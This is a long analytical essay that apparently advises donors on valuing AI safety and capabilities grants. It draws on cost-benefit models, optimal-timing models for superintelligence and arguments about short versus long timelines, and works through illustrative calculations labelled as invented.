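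| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, lowering the assumed initial risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to make optimal spending zero. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, average optimal spending rises to 20.7% of GDP, and the proportion of simulations in which it is zero falls to 12.8%.

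These shares are probably too high. The January 2025 draft, which Jones labels preliminary, appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. At the baseline, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar brings Americans about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend at the baseline is nothing. A rough recalculation suggests that fewer than a quarter of the simulations would then justify any spending.

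This correction weakens the case for spending a large share of GDP on safety research, but it does not make that research a bad investment. The correction follows from assuming that spending a full year of US GDP would reduce risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### From an optimal total to the next dollar

Even if 1% of GDP were the right total, a donor could not work out from it what the next dollar is worth today. At the best total, the next dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit. Spending is now much lower, and the value of the next dollar depends on how the benefit of each extra dollar changes between today's level and the best total.

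The value of additional funding depends on how returns diminish as well as how far spending is below the optimum. If society spends a thousandth of the optimal amount and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth $1,000, because marginal value is inversely proportional to spending. On Jones's exponential curve, the first dollar is worth about $4, even before correcting the cost, and the value of an additional dollar barely falls over the first few billion.

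The slopes differ even more when measured in risk. Jones's baseline implies that the first million dollars removes about a millionth of a basis point. The logarithmic example with $2 billion of total spending gave 0.0144 basis points, roughly 12,000 times as much. Both figures rest on guesses, but they show that the value of a life matters much less than what the research achieves.

The value of funding a particular laboratory or charity is even more uncertain. Jones's curve treats all safety spending as interchangeable, whether it pays for a regulator, a secure data centre or theoretical research. But a small group with an unusually good idea could achieve far more than the average, and a group that cannot find staff may achieve nothing with the next million.

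The claim that AI safety is underfunded a thousandfold comes from dividing Jones's totals by current spending. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), converts 1–8% of American GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, which is 3,000 to 15,000 times the just over $100 million spent on AI safety worldwide in 2024. The upper end contains an error, since 8% would be about $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion.

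The more serious problems are with the two totals. Jones's total includes all spending that lowers the risk, while the $100 million probably leaves out much of what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. If the comparable sum were $1 billion (an invented figure), 1% of GDP would be 290 times as much. Optimal spending exceeds 1% of GDP in about two thirds of the simulations, before correcting the cost, but is zero in a third of them. Society may well spend far too little on AI safety, but these figures do not establish a thousandfold shortfall.

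### A case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of possible US government actions would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over a century, they estimate the risk at about 1.85% per decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

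In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and argue that it would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of survival would rise by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people. At $7 million per life, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations and people in other countries are given no weight.

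These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

AI receives at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the money would go to protection against pandemics. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI research achieved nothing, so a donor needs to test that research separately. On the cautious figures, removing one basis point of risk is worth $64.6 billion to Americans, so $10 billion of AI research pays for itself if it removes about 0.16 basis points. The invented rate of 0.0144 basis points per million dollars is roughly 900 times the rate needed to break even.

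Two of the assumptions matter especially for AI. Ord's 10% includes existential catastrophes that could leave most people alive but permanently without control of their future, so counting all of them as mass deaths overstates the number of lives at stake. But Shulman and Thornley also spread the risk evenly over the century. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years would place most of the AI risk in this decade, which would make research now look considerably more valuable.

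### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, think the largest loss from extinction is the people who would never live. Their argument needs three premises: the future could hold an enormous number of people, their lives would probably be good, and it is better if more good lives exist. If a trillion people would live after us provided humanity survives, lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 100 million future lives in expectation, 125 times the number of present lives it saves.

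Many people reject the third premise. On a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist, failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Others accept that future people matter but would not let them outweigh everyone alive by a factor of a hundred.

Shulman and Thornley worry instead that the argument would justify too much. If the loss is overwhelming, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting medical care and pensions to pay for underground refuges. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should instead ask governments to fund everything that passes a normal cost-benefit test, which they expect would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

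Private donors do not need voters' permission, so they can give future lives whatever weight they think is right. That weight multiplies the value of each basis point of risk reduction. It has a weaker effect on how much society should spend in total, because returns diminish. In Jones's model, giving some weight to future people triples the value at stake but less than doubles the optimal share of GDP to spend.

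The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that high risk makes the future shorter, and so lowers the value of surviving any one danger. Suppose every later century carries the same risk of extinction, k. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to enter another 1/k centuries. Lowering this century's risk by Δ therefore gains, in expectation,

**Δ ÷ k centuries**

If k is 0.1%, surviving this century is worth 1,000 further centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one basis point gains ten years. If k is 20%, survival is worth only five further centuries, and the same reduction gains about 18 days. Even removing all of this century's 20% risk would gain one century, because another danger would probably end humanity soon afterwards. On this model, believing that the world is extremely dangerous is a reason to doubt that safety work has astronomical value, though people who believe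 this often conclude that it does.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build very dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed on protection. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, each basis point of risk removed now again gains ten years.

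A later fall in risk matters to a donor even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth about 105 centuries on average, 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. But the fall has to be large and lasting. If the risk dropped only to 2% per century, survival would be worth 50 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect a drop to very low levels.

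This dispute barely changes the case for people alive today. They cannot live for hundreds of centuries under ordinary conditions, so dangers that far ahead hardly affect what they gain from surviving AI.

### Earlier arrival for people alive today

To value capabilities research, we need a value for each day that AI arrives earlier, which may be negative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if they care only about their own lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

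Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

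The 97% limit is based on average life expectancy. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, but few people would call that acceptable. Bostrom presents the calculation as a starting point and adds several complications, the first being that people can wait while safety improves.

Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if people launch now, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Then

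**Best delay = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

and the best delay is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that s is 0.105. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is 8.1 months. If it is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it is 5%, people should launch at once.

The next table uses the same rate of safety progress and shows how the best delay changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds further assumptions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

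| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years by 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, people need to wait only briefly. If it hardly improves, waiting brings little, and they should launch early or, when the danger is extreme, never.

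The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom also gives the actual number of deaths, 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are young enough to live through a delay. At an initial risk of 20%, using the actual rate in the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years.

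People would choose different launch dates for superintelligence. An old or seriously ill person may have no chance of surviving a long delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI. Giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. If new medicines were developed without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay, which would favour a later launch.

Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before the technology exists from a pause between its invention and its wide use. Researchers could learn quickly during the pause because they would have the system to test. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year until the system exists, then 70% a year for about four months and 25% over the following year. The best plan is to build the system immediately and launch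 it after 1.3 years of testing, 3.7 years before its default arrival date. If the initial risk is 80%, the best launch date is three years after that default date.

A capabilities grant can speed up only the first stage. It does not make companies pause afterwards, and competition might prevent a pause. The grant could therefore shorten the preparation without leading to the testing that makes the plan worthwhile. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or move development to less careful countries. Chips could also accumulate during the pause, making progress dangerously fast when work resumes.

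*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not endorse a particular policy, and it leaves future generations for later work. In a discussion of the paper, a reply apparently by Bostrom says that the person-affecting view is not necessarily the right one overall. Critics still worry about how people will use the argument. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and finds that abhorrent in present circumstances.

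### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains its simplest model. Society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. When society switches it off, both the growth and the risk stop. The best time to do so is when

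**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ**

Running the AI for another year adds g times a year's consumption, but carries a probability δ of losing the value of being alive. At the start, people are relatively poor, so the extra consumption is worth the risk. As they get richer, a further rise in consumption matters less to them, and being alive is worth more.

If AI brings 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should run it until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's consumption. For Americans today, the figure is about six, so the AI is worth switching on. How long to run it depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the AI should run for 80 years, with a 55% total risk of extinction. If wellbeing levels off more quickly (with a curvature coefficient of 2), it should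 run for about five years, with a total risk of about 5%.

In the second case, even unlimited wealth adds only modest value, because a year of life is now worth six years of today's consumption and could never be worth more than seven. Cures for disease change the result much more than extra income does, because the lives they save can directly offset the lives that AI puts at risk. Jones found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI lowers mortality.

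The simple model assumes no growth without AI, so it exaggerates what people lose by switching AI off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if wellbeing levels off slowly and either people discount the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Across the cases, the effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27%.

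### When acceleration does net good

In these models, acceleration does net harm if the added risk from losing a year of preparation outweighs the value of getting the benefits a year earlier.

The break-even point depends on whose interests count and what AI can do. For people alive today, the largest possible benefit is an end to nearly all deaths. About 0.8% of the population dies each year, so getting AI a year earlier breaks even if it raises the chance that everyone dies by 0.8 percentage points. If AI brings only wealth, and wellbeing levels off as in the second case above, getting unlimited riches a year earlier is worth at most one year's consumption per person. Forty remaining years in such a world would be worth 280 years' consumption, so the break-even point is at most about 0.4 percentage points.

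| What the donor counts | Acceleration does net harm if a lost year adds more than |
|---|---|
| People alive today, AI ends nearly all deaths | 0.8 percentage points |
| People alive today, AI brings only wealth | 0.4 percentage points |
| Future generations, AI ends other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1 percentage points |
| Future generations lasting a million years, no other existential risks | 0.0001 percentage points |

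The 0.1% and million-year figures are invented. All the thresholds assume that the initial risk from AI is small. If the risk were larger, the thresholds would be somewhat lower, because the benefits arrive only if humanity survives.

If future generations count, getting AI a year earlier is much harder to justify when it means a year less to prepare, because one year is a tiny part of the very long future that extinction would end. The exception is when AI could remove other serious dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk from AI and finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish decision-makers should accept even larger risks, since they count only the loss of their own lives.

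Whether acceleration is worthwhile also depends on how much risk a lost year of safety work adds. If the initial risk is 5% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, losing that year adds 0.5 percentage points. Acceleration is then worthwhile for people alive today if AI would end nearly all deaths, but not if it would bring only wealth. If the initial risk is 20%, losing the year adds 2 percentage points, and acceleration fails every test in the table. If the initial risk is 2%, losing the year adds 0.2 points, and acceleration passes both tests for people alive today.

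Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still favour speed if they believe that waiting would not make it safer, or if they expect the leading developer to be more careful than the rivals who would catch up during a delay. Someone who thinks the risk is quite low may oppose speed because they think a little more preparation would remove most of it.

Whether earlier AI is good or bad matters less for a small grant than these large numbers suggest. In the example above, a million dollars of capabilities research brought AI forward by at most 32 seconds. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would save about 60 lives, even if AI ended all deaths and its earlier arrival added no risk. With similarly invented figures, a million dollars of safety research reduced risk by 0.0144 basis points, which saved about 11,500 lives in expectation.

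## How short and long timelines change the return

Most of the examples so far have used a single arrival date for transformative AI. When several dates are possible, a donor needs to estimate how likely each one is and how much good the grant would do if transformative AI arrived then. The good the grant would do is its leverage on that timeline, c × r × v in the formula.

The probability that transformative AI arrives early is different from the share of a grant's expected benefit that comes from early arrival, though people often confuse the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grant does six times as much good if transformative AI arrives before 2030 as it does if AI arrives later. If a donor gives early arrival a 20% chance, that case accounts for 60% of the grant's expected benefit. The donor can therefore believe that AI will probably arrive late and still sensibly choose projects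 that mostly matter if it arrives early.

### Why short timelines may offer more leverage

If timelines are short, less money and fewer people will have gone into safety research by the time advanced AI arrives. Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that each person contributes more in expectation in this case, because fewer others will have had time to work on the problem. Under the logarithmic rule, where every doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, an extra dollar is worth twice as much when total spending ends up half as large.

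Systems built on a short timeline are also easier to foresee. An AI that arrives in 2028 will probably come from an existing company and resemble today's models, so researchers can already test their methods on similar systems. In 2020, Kokotajlo pointed out in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* that some people who worry about safety already work at the companies likely to build AI on a short timeline. On a longer timeline, a less sympathetic company or a national government may build it, and these people would have much less influence there.

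In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that short timelines are riskier and that most work achieves more where the risk is higher. He also suggests that people may plan better when a problem is close and concrete. He adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives late, but work aimed at long timelines is less likely to help if AI arrives early.

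Higher risk increases the value of research only up to a point. If research shifts the odds of catastrophe by a small fixed proportion, the probability P of catastrophe changes in proportion to P × (1 − P). The same work removes 4.4 times as much risk when P is 30% as when it is 5%, but only as much at 95% as at 5%. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in catastrophe therefore has a reason to work on later ones.

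Multiplier's 2026 blog post *Timelines to what?* turns these arguments into weights. It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029, on the grounds that work on those years is more neglected and easier to target, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The last column below uses milder multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds.

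| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after Multiplier's weights | Share after milder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The answer depends heavily on the weights, which have a weak basis. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and according to the post itself, they may be totally wrong.

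The post applies these weights to the choice between starting work at once and first taking a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would begin in January 2027 and make the graduate 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036. A donor who funds scholarships faces the same choice. Without the weights, the degree comes out slightly ahead, with 63 units of benefit against 60 for starting work at once. With them, it yields 61 units against 87, because the student misses the two years that count most. With the milder weights, the degree is still worse, but the gap is smaller, at 67 units against 72.

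### The case for longer timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, disputes this. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Longer timelines give research more time to pay off. New researchers can train others, early results can guide later work, and people can learn which dangers deserve attention. The effective altruism community has historically grown by about 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years and 6 to 56 times as large after 18.

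Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if automation comes late, since the same obstacles would slow progress before and after it. Institutions would get more warning, and safety researchers might have more time with AI systems that match human ability and remain under control. During that time, a funder could buy as much AI labour as it wanted without having to find and train anyone.

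The growth argument shows that the whole community could achieve more by 2045, but it applies less directly to one more dollar, because every dollar that others add lowers the value of the next one. Growth raises a grant's leverage only if the grant's own effects grow, for example because it pays for someone who later trains ten others, or if later researchers make today's results more useful. Forethought accepts part of this, since it expects fewer great opportunities on longer timelines as governments and other philanthropists take up the problem.

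### How good the future would be after success

Forethought's more original point concerns v. It is worth more to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, if people would go on to do something good with the future. Taylor and MacAskill write the value of a piece of work, on a given timeline, as

**Value gained = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The subscript 0 means without the work, and 1 means with it. Suppose the work raises P from 0.80 to 0.81 and K from 0.20 to 0.21 (invented figures). The first term, the gain from reducing takeover risk, is then 0.002. The second term, the gain from improving the future, is 0.0081, which is about four times as large even though P and K each rise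 by 0.01.

The comparison of K across timelines assumes that nearly all the value lies in a near-best future, and that reaching one requires avoiding several failures. Each row of the table assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance, without an AI takeover, of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
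| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People then reflecting well and reaching workable bargains | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future (K) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. A donor who wants to reduce takeover risk should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if the money would remove at least that much more risk there than in the 2035 scenario. The published figures for how much more the future is worth with automation in 2035 than in 2045 are 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. But Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published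 0.14, and correcting this lowers the 93% to about 75%.

MacAskill's estimates are about a quarter of Taylor's or less, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power. That disagreement mostly doesn't affect how one date compares with another. The differences between dates are fairly small, and in several places the authors call their numbers "illegible guesses". They say the short timeline could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day, and that they initially expected the longest to come out best.

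China was the main reason they changed their minds. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country if automation comes in 2027, 30% if it comes in 2035 and 50% if it comes in 2045. If China does gain that lead, Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely. For the United States, Taylor puts the risk of a coup at 22% if automation comes in 2027 and 7% if it comes in 2045.

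One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. The note does give some reasons, including that China may build its own chip industry and may be better at expanding factories quickly. But the premise matters a lot. If China's chance stayed at 10% and America's rose to make up the difference, Taylor's figure for avoiding extreme concentration would rise from 76% in 2027 to about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045, and the first row would favour the longest timeline.

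A donor who counts only the survival of people alive today can ignore most of this. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, about 6% of the people alive at the end of 2027 would die by the end of 2035 and 13% by the end of 2045, so preventing a catastrophe at those later dates would save slightly fewer of them.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if automation comes soon. Funders have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on automation around 2045, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided takeover. It is unsure whether such work would achieve more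 or less by then, partly because today's safety community would probably have less influence over whoever is building AI. Greenblatt calls the argument about work on better futures the most sympathetic one on the other side, though he does not currently accept it.

### Work that money cannot hurry

The date also matters because some work takes years whatever the budget. Toby Ord discussed this in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. A building crew has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and deep research may likewise need a long series of results, each depending on the last. Ord calls this serial depth.

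A standard formula from computing shows what extra money can do in such a case. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence and a funder pays for m times as many people, the project takes

**New duration = old duration × (s + (1 − s)/m)**

Suppose a project would take one researcher five years, and 40% of the work is sequential (both figures are invented). Ten researchers would need 2.3 years, and no number of researchers could finish in less than two. The ten would also use 23 years of salary instead of five. If transformative AI is 18 months away, the project is worth nothing at any budget unless its early results are useful on their own.

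Automated researchers could shorten some of these steps. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, agents could train a model with a new method in half an hour. But they can't study a model that nobody has built yet or make a regulator trust a new testing body before it has a track record.

Serial depth is a reason to start early, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most. He also gave a strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Early researchers may work on the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do work that better tools would later make easy. Ord thought specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

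Other kinds of work are worth more when started early, including correcting the field's direction, improving its skills and organisations, and attracting people who will attract others. Ord thought such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, political influence and general skills, because people can redirect them once the danger is clearer.

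In 2014 he therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and direction, and more of the following decades on specific research. In a survey at the time, AI experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them gave even odds by 2050. That first decade is now over and most forecast dates are much closer, so the same reasoning now supports putting far more effort into specific research than it did then.

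In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies a similar test to a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he thinks there is a one in five chance that it comes within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Greenblatt gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within about five years, and on that forecast the book would keep only half of its expected value.

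Ord recognises that the test leaves out leverage. Safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next best.

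### Which research suits which timeline

The following table sorts common kinds of work by the arrival date that favours them.

| Work | Favoured by | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Applying known safety techniques to current models | Short timelines | It can begin at once, and future systems may differ too much for the results to carry over |
| Detailed plans for using existing safeguards | Short timelines | Developers will have no time to wait for better ones |
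| Basic theory | Long timelines | Results build on one another, and good theory depends less on the design of today's models |
| Training new researchers | Long timelines | Students need years before they contribute, and can then teach others |
| Founding institutions and research fields | Long timelines | They grow slowly and need time to win trust |
| Building up safety research in China | Long timelines | It takes years, and China is more likely to be a leading developer by then |
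| Paying AI systems to do safety research | Medium and long timelines | Slower progress leaves more time with capable systems that people can still control |

The categories are rough. A three-month course that moves an experienced engineer into safety research may produce results within a year, while a programme for high school students probably needs ten years. Work for short timelines can also have lasting effects, since it builds a group of researchers who can move to other problems if timelines turn out to be long.

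Slow projects can grow a lot. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. But Ord picked these successes with hindsight, and a donor considering a new institution today should allow for the many that close or stay small.

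Among slow projects, building general capacity is usually safer than funding research for a particular distant scenario. Someone with a policy degree can take whatever job turns out to matter. Research into how governments should handle AI in 2045 depends on guesses about who will be building it and how, and Multiplier adds that such research will also have more competition by then. Ord illustrates the uncertainty by looking back nine years, to before the transformer.

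People disagree about which kind of work is short of money. Ord suspects that the AI safety community is betting on AI arriving early, rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that the full range of its work is hard to know. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, thinks current efforts rely too heavily on plans that help only if AI arrives within ten years. A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a copy of Forethought's note, also thinks medium and long timelines are neglected. But someone replying to *Broad Timelines* argues that much research outside alignment assumes there is plenty of time, and that too few people are trying to delay AI. If Ord and Tsvi are right, the next dollar for a slow project is worth more than the general argument for short timelines would suggest.

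### A calculation with two timelines

The worked example for safety research can be extended to two timelines, again with invented inputs. On the short timeline, the field spends a total (S) of $2 billion before transformative AI arrives, and each doubling of that spending reduces risk by 0.2 percentage points (d). On the long timeline, it spends $20 billion, and each doubling reduces risk by 1 percentage point, because researchers have had time for work that can't be rushed. As before, a grant reduces risk by its size times d ÷ (S × ln 2).

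| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending (S) | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Cut in risk per doubling (d) | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Cut from an extra $10 million | 0.144 basis points | 0.072 basis points |
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Contribution to the expected cut | 0.043 basis points | 0.050 basis points |

The grant removes about 0.094 basis points in expectation. Its leverage is twice as high on the short timeline because total spending differs tenfold between the two timelines, while d differs only fivefold. The long timeline still accounts for 54% of the expected benefit because it is more than twice as likely.

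That slim lead disappears if the short timeline's probability is one third instead of 30%, if the long timeline's total spending is $23.3 billion instead of $20 billion, or if each doubling on the short timeline removes 0.233 points instead of 0.2. The next table shows the effect of larger changes, made one at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of the benefit from the short timeline |
|---|---|
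| None | 46% |
| The short timeline has a 50% chance | 67% |
| Total spending on the long timeline reaches $50 billion | 68% |
| A doubling on the long timeline removes only 0.5 points | 63% |
| The additional share is 0.8 on the short timeline and 0.5 on the long | 58% |
| Half the grant is still unspent when AI arrives on the short timeline | 30% |
| The future is worth 54% more on the long timeline (MacAskill, 2035) | 36% |
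| The future is worth 25% less on the long timeline (Taylor, 2045, corrected) | 53% |

A donor could fall on either side of the one-third mark depending only on which current forecast they use. If the short timeline covers the next five years, Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI is below the mark, and Greenblatt's even odds of fully automated AI research are above it.

Total spending is almost as uncertain. A field that starts at $500 million a year spends about $6 billion over eight years if it grows by 10% annually, and $10 billion if it grows by 25%. Over 18 years the totals are $23 billion and $109 billion. If the long timeline means 2035 and the total is $10 billion, funding has the same leverage as under the short timeline. If it means 2045 and growth is fast, leverage falls to about a tenth of that. This fits Forethought's view that funders have the most leverage around 2035,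 provided that a doubling removes a full point of risk by then.

On a long timeline, the reduction in risk per doubling of spending, d, may be less than a full percentage point. If research starts to help at $20 million, as in the earlier example, spending doubles about ten times on the way to $20 billion, so a full point per doubling would remove ten percentage points of risk in total. Someone who thinks the risk on a long timeline would be only 5% even without research has to use a d of 0.5 or less, and the short timeline then supplies most of the benefit.

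A larger share of a donor's gift could be additional on a short timeline, because the new Anthropic money may arrive too late to pay for urgent projects, so a gift to one of them is less likely to replace it. But the shortage of researchers reduces the return on a short timeline, because a laboratory may be unable to spend a large grant within a year except by raising salaries.

### Choosing between two grants

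When a donor chooses between projects, it matters which timeline supplies more of the benefit, unless each project works equally well on both. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million. The first is an engineering project that applies known techniques. It achieves the full effect from the table on the short timeline but only half on the long one, where its methods are partly out of date. The second is a training programme that achieves a tenth of the full effect on the short timeline and one and a half times the full effect on the long one.

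| Project | Cut if AI comes early | Cut if AI comes late | Expected cut at 30% early | Expected cut at 50% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| Training programme | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.061 |

The figures are in basis points. The training programme is better if the chance of an early arrival is below 36%, and the engineering project is better above that. A donor who puts the chance at 30% should therefore fund the training programme, and one who puts it at 50% should fund the engineering project, even if they agree about everything else. Neither loses much by being slightly wrong about the probability. At 30%, for example, the training programme removes only about 17% more risk than the engineering project.

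### Capabilities research on each timeline

The timeline affects both how much a capabilities research grant changes the arrival date and how valuable that change is. A one-off grant gives the field a lead that shrinks as ideas get harder to find. Using the earlier invented figures, in which software efficiency triples each year and β is 0.5, about 19% of the lead remains after three years and almost none after twenty. If feedback from AI research lowers β to 0.2, about half remains after three years and 1% after twenty. A capabilities grant made today therefore has almost no effect on a distant arrival date.

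The same safety example can be used to estimate how much risk a lost year of preparation adds. Suppose the field would have spent $500 million in that year on the short timeline and $1.5 billion on the long one. Losing that spending adds 0.08 percentage points of risk on the short timeline and 0.11 on the long one. Both increases are below the limits of 0.4 and 0.8 points at which acceleration stops being worthwhile for people alive today. For a donor who counts future generations, the limit is at most about 0.1 points, so acceleration is at best close to break-even.

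These cost estimates are probably too low, especially on the short timeline, because they include only the money. If three years remain and a safety project needs three years of sequential work, losing one year can keep the project from finishing in time.

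## Spending now or saving for later

A donor who waits a year to give earns a return on the money and may learn more about which research works. But if transformative AI arrives during that year, the money can no longer help prevent a catastrophe. The best projects may also have closed or found other funders by the end of the year.

### A break-even condition

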